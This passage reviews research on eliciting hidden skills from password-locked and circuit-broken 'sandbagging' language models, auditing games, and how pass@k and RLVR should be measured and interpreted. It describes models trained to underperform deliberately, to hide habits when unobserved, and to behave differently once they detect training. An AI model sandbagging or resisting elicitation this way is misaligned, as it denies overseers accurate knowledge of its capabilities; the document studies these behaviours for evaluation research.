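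All of these methods can elicit a hidden skill, yet the largest figure is more than 60 times the smallest. An evaluator who counted anything above 10,000 bits as teaching would have classified a successful run of expert iteration on the programming model as teaching, although the password shows that the model could already write the programs. The experiments with locked models confirm that a large supply of bits is poor evidence of teaching. A count of absorbed bits, such as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, should do better, because it can stay small when one or two solutions are enough to elicit the skill.

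The first two rows support Roger's explanation for MMLU less than they appear to. If 250 labels are enough, they carry at most 500 bits, as much as one 500-token solution. This match is partly a coincidence, because most of the bits in a written solution concern its wording.

We can also calculate how many labels an ideal learner would need. Suppose the hidden skill gives the right answer 60% of the time, with the other 40% spread evenly over the wrong options, while the weak model only guesses. Each label then provides on average 0.4 bits of evidence for the hidden skill over guessing. After 25 labels, the learner has 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Fine-tuning needed roughly ten times as many labels, so the small amount of information per label explains only part of that number. The rest is probably because fine-tuning does not compare two hypotheses, and on a small set of labels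 it can lower the loss by memorizing the answer letters.

### Whether the demonstrations taught the skill

The password proves that the model already had the skill, but a demonstration by GPT-4 could still have taught it something more. Greenblatt and colleagues ran two comparisons that help separate elicitation from teaching.

They first fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model, which the locked models were already imitating. These answers contain almost nothing about how to solve the problems better, but scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any further training can weaken some locks a little. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations and can explain only a small part of the main result. It was strongest after four times as many passes over the data.

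The second comparison used demonstrations from Llama-7B, a model of intermediate ability. The locked models ended up with higher scores than Llama-7B itself. They cannot have copied the additional correct answers from Llama-7B, which would have got them wrong, so the improvement beyond its level is elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model had difficulty reproducing all of Llama-7B's mistakes. Yet the scores often stayed far below the password level, however many of these demonstrations the model was trained on. The extra bits did not help because some of them taught the model to perform as badly as Llama-7B.

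Building the lock also produced a rough control. The weak model, Pythia-1B, had trained on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 programs or 1,250 math solutions, and remained weak. A few hundred good demonstrations evidently do not teach programming to a model that lacks the skill, though Pythia-1B is also much smaller than the locked models.

A stricter control is a twin of the locked model that lacks only the hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five such pairs from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out safety warnings, that it showed only if the prompt indicated that no one would review the response. The other model never had the habit. Ten kinds of prompt attack elicited the habit no more often from the first model than from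 the second. The researchers then trained both models on 450 open examples of the habit, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the habit emerged faster in the model that already had it.

The difference shrank when Kane and colleagues trained too large a share of the parameters, because both models then learned the habit quickly. When they trained too small a share, neither model learned anything. This is direct evidence, from models that are otherwise alike, that hidden content makes learning easier. But both models in each pair were capable of leaving out a warning, and they differed in how they tended to behave. A similar experiment on pairs that differ in a skill would be more informative here.

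### Later tests on larger models

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. (*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test.) Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the scores with and without the password. There was no sign that larger models were harder to unlock.

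The same study located the lock inside the models. At a given layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and the states with and without the password differ mainly along one direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along this direction was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Le and colleagues moved it gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then rose sharply and levelled off. Setting the position to its unlocked value at five layers recovered 94 to 101% of the gap across the eleven models.

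A lock of this kind behaves like a switch, which in principle takes a single bit to set. The direction also depended little on the subject. Le and colleagues found it from a few school science questions and used it to unlock questions about hazardous biology, recovering about 90% of that gap. The school science questions do not contain the biology, so that knowledge must already have been in the model. An outside auditor could not simply repeat this, because finding the direction requires examples of the model answering honestly. Without the password, the same approach recovered only about 28%.

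The largest locked models come from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organizations. One team locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B so that they imitated a version with 8 billion parameters. The copy called Cedar did this on most tasks, and the copy called Oak did it only on hacking challenges. A second team, which did not know which of five models were locked, could fine-tune each one on a transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving one problem.

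One transcript was enough to unlock both models, although the team ran out of time and tested Oak on the hacking challenges only after the game. Cedar always ended above its password score. Oak gained 35 percentage points from the transcript but only 13 from the password. Any gain beyond the password score could come from elicitation or teaching. The locking had lowered Oak's score on one set of reasoning problems by 8 points, with or without the password, so a password score can understate what the original model could do. The transcript may also have taught Oak some hacking tactics. A locked model therefore provides a clean test of elicitation only up to its password score.

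Two of the models without locks also gained about 10 points on some tasks from a single demonstration, so the second team could not treat quick improvement as proof of a lock. It classified only two of the five models correctly.

One task in the game shows that a few bits can also teach. The models played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against a program that always made the same replies. A demonstration showed a sequence of moves that would work every time, and most models that trained on it reached nearly 100%. A player who moves first chooses among nine squares, then seven, five, three and one, so there are at most 945 sequences of choices, and specifying one takes less than 10 bits. The low count does not indicate elicitation here, because the test repeats a single question and the demonstration contains the answer. In that respect, the demonstration resembles the French–English dictionary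 that Greenblatt and colleagues rule out as a prompt.

The two locks also differed in how far a demonstration carried over to other tasks. Training on one transcript on graduate-level science raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's score on those challenges. The transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found therefore depends on the lock. If an evaluator trains a model on one task and sees no improvement on another, the model may still have the second skill.

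### Circuit-broken models

Hofstätter and colleagues built a harder test in 2025 by adding *circuit breaking* to the password lock. Circuit breaking is further training that pushes the model's internal states away from their normal values whenever the password is missing. According to Le and colleagues' account of the results, both prompting and fine-tuning could elicit hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code.

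Le and colleagues had much less success with circuit-broken models they made themselves. Neither fine-tuning nor any of their edits to the internal states recovered more than 19% of the gap. The models still had the skill, since their accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original ceiling, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter restored the ordinary lock.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains the difference with experiments on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary lock, the early layers encode the lock's instruction along one direction, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Changing the direction at a single layer between these two points restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs. Circuit breaking changes the whole state in layer after layer, so the next layer undoes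 a correction made at any one layer. Inserting the traces that the password leaves in the model's memory of the prompt instead restored full performance on all three models, and the exact content of the password made surprisingly little difference.

Success is also harder to measure on these models. Le and colleagues tested an edit on one of the circuit-broken models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model ranked highest. When they had it generate free text, much of the output was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

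*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also tested the released models, and its results don't fully match those of either study. This table shows the percentage of correct answers from two versions of Mistral after three of the treatments.

| Treatment | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
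|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on a few examples | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA on a few examples | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning on a few examples worked well on only one of the four models, the circuit-broken base model. On the password-locked models, it did far worse than putting five examples in the prompt. If those examples have four options each, their labels carry at most 10 bits. The same models could use those bits when they were in the prompt, so a shortage of information cannot explain why fine-tuning failed. To guard against prompts like this, Greenblatt and colleagues had included a correct example in every MMLU prompt during locking, which trained their model to disregard it. The number of bits needed to unlock a skill therefore depends on the lock and the method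 as well as on the skill.

The circuit-broken models have the skill at nearly full strength, but a small amount of training may leave their scores low, just as it would if they had never learned it. An evaluator who sees a low score could therefore wrongly conclude that the skill is absent.

Niyigaba and colleagues also studied models that answered badly because they were following an instruction, not because of a lock in their weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning with LoRA raised the MMLU score from 16.5% to an average of 74.5%, with a spread of about 12 points across five runs. Small samples can work on large models, but a single run is unreliable.

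### Artificial locks and natural hidden skills

Most of these locks were the last thing the model learned, in a short fine-tuning run that may be easy to reverse. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch. The task was to apply a sequence of functions, chosen from a list of 32, to four numbers. Without the password, half of the functions left the numbers unchanged. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the functions first and the lock afterwards. Both amounts were small, so at least on this toy task, unlocking takes little data even when the lock was there from the start.

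A larger difference is that the experimenters had trained each locked model to do its task well and to associate that performance with a password. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this makes the skill more *salient*, meaning easier for training to bring out than a skill that happens to go unused. Their weak models had also learned to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning some good attempts to start from. For both reasons, it may take more data to elicit a skill that nobody deliberately hid.

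Roger is also concerned about a model that hides an ability it has never displayed, such as a new kind of cyberattack. Its training would contain no example of the attack, so the model would have to work it out from more general skills. Roger proposes testing this with a model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh but has learned to do badly at mathematics in Welsh.

Greenblatt and colleagues had run a similar experiment. They trained a model to solve MATH problems correctly in English and to imitate a weak model when the problems were in Spanish with the formulas in a different notation. The model saw no correct solutions in the Spanish format during locking. A few correct examples were enough to make it solve problems in that format, which suggests that elicitation can combine skills the model had only shown separately, although solving math problems in Spanish is very different from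 inventing a cyberattack.

A model that underperforms deliberately might also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being trained. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that its method worked only if the model could not tell training from deployment. Otherwise the model could do well in training and underperform again afterwards, even if the training data contained enough bits to identify the right behaviour.

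The best evidence so far on natural cases concerns habits. An automated search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has no way to run any, a habit that no experimenter had planted, but it found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating 5% of an adapter's parameters. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for the false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

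Safety training may have made the model resist those two in particular. But Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, also needed fewer parameters to learn to express it openly than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. Safety training wouldn't make a model resist using Greek or mentioning birds, so content already in the model seems to have this advantage even without an artificial lock.

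## What pass@k measures and how many bits the checker adds

Most models have no password that would reveal a hidden skill. Researchers can instead sample many answers to the same problem and see whether any of them is right. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer passes independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

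and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest procedure is to sample exactly *k* answers to each problem and note whether any passed, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues proposed a steadier method in 2021, for tests of programming ability. The experimenter draws a larger number of samples, *n*, counts the correct ones, *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* samples would contain at least one of them:

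pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose 2 of 100 samples are correct and *k* is 10. A random group of ten leaves out the first correct sample with probability 90/100 and, if it does, leaves out the second with probability 89/99. It therefore leaves out both about 81% of the time, so the pass@10 estimate is about 0.19.

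Putting the observed pass rate of 2% into the first formula gives 0.18. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this shortcut underestimates pass@*k* on average whenever *k* is above 1, while the counting method is unbiased. The counting method needs at least *k* samples, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer.

### Why rare successes matter

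Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) states the usual conclusion that a high pass@*k* shows the correct line of reasoning is within the model's sampling distribution, where reinforcement learning can find it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the *k* samples is correct. They found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when *k* is large.

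Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and the trained model solves it 60% of the time. The base model's success counts only because a checker with the answer key picked it out. It is therefore weaker evidence of elicitation, where training makes an existing skill more reliable, than it first seems.

### Ten bits from the answer key

If a model writes 1,024 answers and exactly one is right, identifying it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The model may be unable to pick it out, so the checker supplies these bits. If four of the answers are right, narrowing the choice to those four takes only 8 bits.

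The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is at most *k* times the chance of success in a single attempt. Checking therefore lowers the surprisal of a success by at most log₂ *k* bits, which is 5 bits for 32 samples and 10 for 1,024.

The checker's bits help only with the problem being checked, unlike the few bits that elicit a skill. For example, the 3 bits that tell a model to translate French words into English improve its answers for every later word. At *k* = 1,024, the checker can supply up to 300 bits across a set of 30 problems without making the model any better at the thirty-first.

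*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that a solver allowed to check *n* answers succeeds with at most the combined probability of the *n* + 1 most likely answers, where the extra one is a final unchecked guess. If an answer has *b* bits and all possibilities are equally likely, the solver needs 2ᵇ − 1 checks to be certain of success. Each well-chosen bit of knowledge about the answer halves the number of checks needed. How much of a success one can credit to the model therefore depends on the number of bits in the answer.

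### Answers one can guess

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes just under 10 bits to specify. A program that guesses at random has a pass@1024 of about 0.64, and one that counts up from 0 solves every problem within 1,000 attempts without doing any mathematics.

Some test sets are much easier to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark. The correct answers to these problems took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any further training, reached a pass@*k* of 1 at 8,192 samples. With that many samples, the checker can add up to 13 bits, and choosing among 30 values takes only 4.9.

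| Samples *k* | Most bits the checker can add | Random guessing, 1,000 possible answers | Random guessing, 30 possible answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Language models rarely guess so blindly. A model that works out only that an AIME answer is even and below 250 has supplied 3 bits by cutting the possibilities from 1,000 to 125. If it guesses at random among those, it needs only 128 samples to reach a pass@*k* of 0.64. A high pass@*k* can therefore come mostly from the checker, with little reasoning by the model.

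Guessing almost never works when the answer is a program or a formal proof. Suppose a random program has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing all the tests for a problem. With 1,024 attempts the chance is still only 2⁻⁹⁰, so when a model succeeds, about 90 of the 100 bits must have come from the model. This holds only if the tests are demanding. If a problem has ten tests with yes/no answers, a program that answers at random passes all of them about once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues regard pass@*k* as reliable for code because passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. Their base models overtook the trained ones on code too, which lucky guessing can't explain.

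### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-pass@*k*, where CoT stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The formula is the same, but *c* counts only samples that have a correct final answer and reasoning that a second language model approves. If that model rejects the reasoning in one of the two correct samples from the earlier example, the estimate falls from 0.19 to 0.10.

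They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter judge read each solution three times. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@*k*, and sometimes overtook it, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@*k* for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

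The judge was meant to catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. On an AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, for example, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also argue that scoring only a model's final answers can improve its reasoning. Valid reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so training favours it.

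Their comparison is only as reliable as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the original one, on 720 correct solutions and on altered copies of them. The table gives the percentage each judge accepted.

| Alteration | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93 | 98 | 92 |
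| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges mostly rejected a wrong final answer, but accepted it more often when the same wrong number ran through the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers, whether or not the reasoning matched them.

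Some of these alterations may have looked like typing errors, and the experimenters did not check whether later steps used the changed number. Mistaking a rhombus for a square is a much bigger error. Missing errors at random would make the two models look more alike, so random misses alone cannot have produced the gap that Wen and colleagues found. A bias toward the trained model's writing style could have produced it, and nobody has ruled that out.

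CoT-pass@k also adds little to pass@k for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that CoT-pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64 for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

CoT-pass@1024 still lets the checker supply up to 10 bits by picking out a good solution. The model must supply more than it does under pass@1024, because a valid derivation contains far more than 10 bits. With a reliable judge of derivations, math problems would be as hard to pass by guessing as coding problems.

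### Checking by hand

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and read some of the solutions themselves. For AIME 2024, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Base answer each problem many times without writing any reasoning, then removed the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, since those seemed guessable. The pass@*k* curves on the remaining 18 of 30 problems followed a similar pattern to before.

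They then took the problems that a model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts and read every solution that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of its six such problems, excluding a seventh they set aside as ambiguous, and the trained model had one for four of its six. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25.

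The GSM8K result is good evidence that most of the base model's rare successes there were more than luck. The AIME result is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for five out of six extends from 36% to nearly 100%. The filter may also explain part of the disagreement with Wen and colleagues, who kept the guessable problems.

Deciding what counts as valid reasoning is difficult. Yue and colleagues print, as an example of correct reasoning, a solution to a problem about a town of 900 residents and the things they own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, so the model wasn't guessing blindly, but a strict judge should have rejected the solution.

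### Requiring more than one success

Another remedy is to ignore problems that the model solves too rarely. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) had introduced a similar threshold to measure how consistently a model succeeds.

If one model solves each problem on half of its attempts, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At *k* = 10, the first scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5. On Cover@τ with a threshold of 0.8, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.5, which reverses the order.

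Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At *k* = 1,024, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.07%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

On five OMEGA tasks that differed from the training problems, the model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of attempts before GRPO and 22.7% after. At a threshold of 80%, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. Training made the model more reliable, but both elicitation and teaching would do that. The 20% threshold also excludes the evidence most relevant to telling them apart, since a skill that appears once in 100 attempts is a natural candidate for elicitation.

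A threshold just above the guessing rate would suit this question better. Random guessing on AIME succeeds 0.1% of the time, so a model that gets 10 or more of 1,024 samples right is almost certainly not guessing at random. With 30 equally likely answers, the threshold would have to be above 3.3%.

It is more informative still to report the pass rate on each problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts problems by the base model's pass rate:

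- solved easily: above 60%
- reachable: from 10% to 60%
- boundary: below 10%, but with a pass@256 above 0.4, which means a pass rate of at least about 0.2%
- out of reach: anything lower

Sorting problems this way shows where a gain came from, which an average over the benchmark can hide. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.2% to 60% takes about 8 bits, whereas raising it from one in a million to 60% takes about 19. Zhou used one set of samples to sort the problems and another to measure the base model's score, because a problem that enters a group through a lucky success would otherwise make the base model look better than it is.

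### Settings that change the score

The *temperature* controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. Raising it makes answers more varied, which can help at large *k*, but raising it too far makes them incoherent. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both base and trained models. Their base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model changed little, so comparing them at a high temperature would have favoured the trained model.

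The prompt also matters, because a base model may not put its answer where the checker looks for it. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same instructions without worked examples, so that the base model could not learn from the prompt. This makes the comparison fair, but it may understate what the base model can do. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession, it would be reasonable to include a few examples of the format in the prompt.

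A limit on answer length can matter more than either. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, pass@64 on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Under the lower limit, most answers were cut off before the model stated a result. A low pass@*k* is weak evidence of a missing skill if the limit often cuts solutions short.

Estimating pass@*k* for large *k* also takes many samples. Yue and colleagues set *n* equal to the largest *k* on each curve, so at that *k* the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. For the average over 30 problems that each have a true pass@*k* of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times as many samples as *k*, or up to 4,096 per problem for pass@1024.

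Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Pass@k* that rankings of eleven models by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 often failed to settle on AIME within 80 attempts per problem. They recommend estimating each model's average success rate instead, with an uncertainty interval. Their default method starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This works well for ranking models by average accuracy, but it would be a poor way to estimate pass@1024. After 1,024 failures in a row, it would still predict a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 1,024 attempts.

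*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that predict scores at large *k* from an estimate of how pass rates vary across the benchmark. The prediction depends most on pass rates near zero, where a small sample gives the least information. If all 1,024 attempts at a problem fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its pass rate is below about 0.3%.

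The number of attempts is only one limit on an agent, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also varies how many times the model may interact with its environment.

Researchers disagree on how large *k* should be. Yue and colleagues consider 128 or 1,024 samples realistic, though they concede that with an astronomical number even random tokens would eventually form a solution. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer and make models harder to tell apart.

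The number of attempts in the training run is a better guide than any fixed *k* to what reinforcement learning could have found in the base model. The mathematics run at Thinking Machines sampled 32 answers to each problem. A solution with a pass rate of one in 1,024 would appear in only about 3% of these groups of 32. But across 10,000 problems of that difficulty, the run would produce about 300 successes, which might be enough to reinforce a method the problems share.

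## Why reinforcement learning tends to sharpen what the base model can do

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them with many attempts per problem (large *k*). They concluded that RLVR mostly causes *sharpening*, which makes a model more likely to give answers that the base model already gives sometimes.

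### Curves that cross

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested two programming models and a model that answers questions about images. On most benchmarks, the base model overtook the trained one after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

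Their own training runs show how the gap develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, grading eight answers to each of 128 problems at every step. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
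| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps mainly taught the model its training problems. Pass@1 rose by 16 points on those but by only 3 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

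With many attempts, the base model overtakes the RL-trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500 the models from all six scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, with scores from 96.4 to 97.4. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six matched the base model or scored just above it.

Every algorithm's pass@1 on those problems was also more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of how far current methods are from optimal. But with 256 attempts, the checker can supply up to 8 bits per problem. A model that answers only once has to supply those bits itself, so we should not expect any training method to close the whole gap.

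The lists of solved problems support the idea of sharpening more directly. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those and four more. In a block of programming problems, the starting and trained models both solved 19, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as its own likelier answers, although they checked only two problems.

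Newer models show a similar pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 64 attempts, the figures were 51.9% and 43.3%, and with 256 the two models were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. Lucky guesses may partly explain why the base model caught up.

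Training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts the models were given. Those solutions could contain steps that the base model would almost never write on its own.

The distilled model and its RLVR-trained counterpart had learned from different data. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, once with reinforcement learning and once on demonstrations. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt per problem, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, it scored 55.2%, below both the base model (63.2%) and the demonstration-trained model (66.9%). Training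 on demonstrations kept or raised the base model's pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four and raised it slightly on the two AIME sets.

### Two problems are enough

Suppose a test has one algebra problem and one geometry problem, and the base model solves each on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the algebra problem on 90% of its attempts and never solves the geometry problem.

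| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model's average is more than four times the base model's, but from seven attempts on, the base model's is higher. With enough attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model's average can never exceed one half.

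If the pass rate on the geometry problem had fallen to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would score 0.53 at 64 attempts, about the same as with a pass rate of zero. At 4,096 attempts, it would score 0.99. A crossing therefore shows that some correct answers have become rarer, but not that the model can no longer produce them.

### The best update under a penalty

To see whether sharpening has to make some answers rarer, we can work out what reinforcement learning would do if it worked perfectly. Many versions of RLVR reward correct answers but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single problem, let *p*₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of writing the complete answer *y*, let *q*(*y*) be the trained model's, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then tries to maximize

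average reward − β × KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀).

KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log₂(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode an answer using the base model's predictions instead of the trained model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is to multiply each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward:

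*q*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × 2^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the best choice, solve the equation for *R*(*y*) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β log₂ *Z* − β × KL(*q* ‖ *q*\*).

The first term does not depend on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at *q* = *q*\*.

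With pass/fail rewards, this update multiplies the odds of success by 2^(1/β). If β is 0.2, the factor is 32. A 10% pass rate rises to 78%, but a 0.1% pass rate rises only to 3%. Both gain 5 bits of log-odds, but the harder problem starts from much lower odds.

As β shrinks towards zero, wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their relative proportions. The trained model then behaves like the base model with a checker that throws away every failure. If the base model's pass rate is *p*, each correct answer has become exactly 1/*p* times as likely, so

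KL = log₂(1/*p*) = −log₂ *p* bits.

Conditioning the base model on success produces a model whose KL divergence from it is 3.3 bits for a problem with a 10% pass rate and 10 bits for one with a 0.1% pass rate. Wu and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible divergence for a model that always succeeds. A demonstration supplies the same number of bits about which answers are correct.

These bits measure how much the model's behaviour changes on each problem, and their sum across problems is not the amount the model has learned. In the example of the French word with eight readings, making the model always translate takes 3 bits per word, or 3,000 bits over a thousand words, but the model has to learn only one 3-bit choice.

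The ideal update also can't make the pass@*k* curves cross. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@*k* cannot fall for any *k*, as Wu and colleagues point out. The rise in pass@1 follows from the objective, but the loss of correct answers must come from real training's departures from the ideal.

### How real training loses correct answers

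The ideal update treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A change that improves performance on the algebra problem may hurt it on the geometry problem, for instance by making the model use equations when it should draw a diagram.

Once a pass rate has fallen, it is hard to raise again. GRPO can learn from a group of answers only if at least one passes, which happens in about 81% of groups of 16 at a pass rate of 10% but in only 1.6% of them at 0.1%. The algebra problem therefore keeps producing updates while the geometry problem produces almost none, so training does little to bring the geometry pass rate back up.

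The KL penalty does little to prevent this. It averages over the trained model's own answers, so answers the model has stopped giving hardly count. Lowering a 10% pass rate to zero can add as little as log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, to the KL divergence, while raising it to 90% adds at least 2.5 bits. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower.

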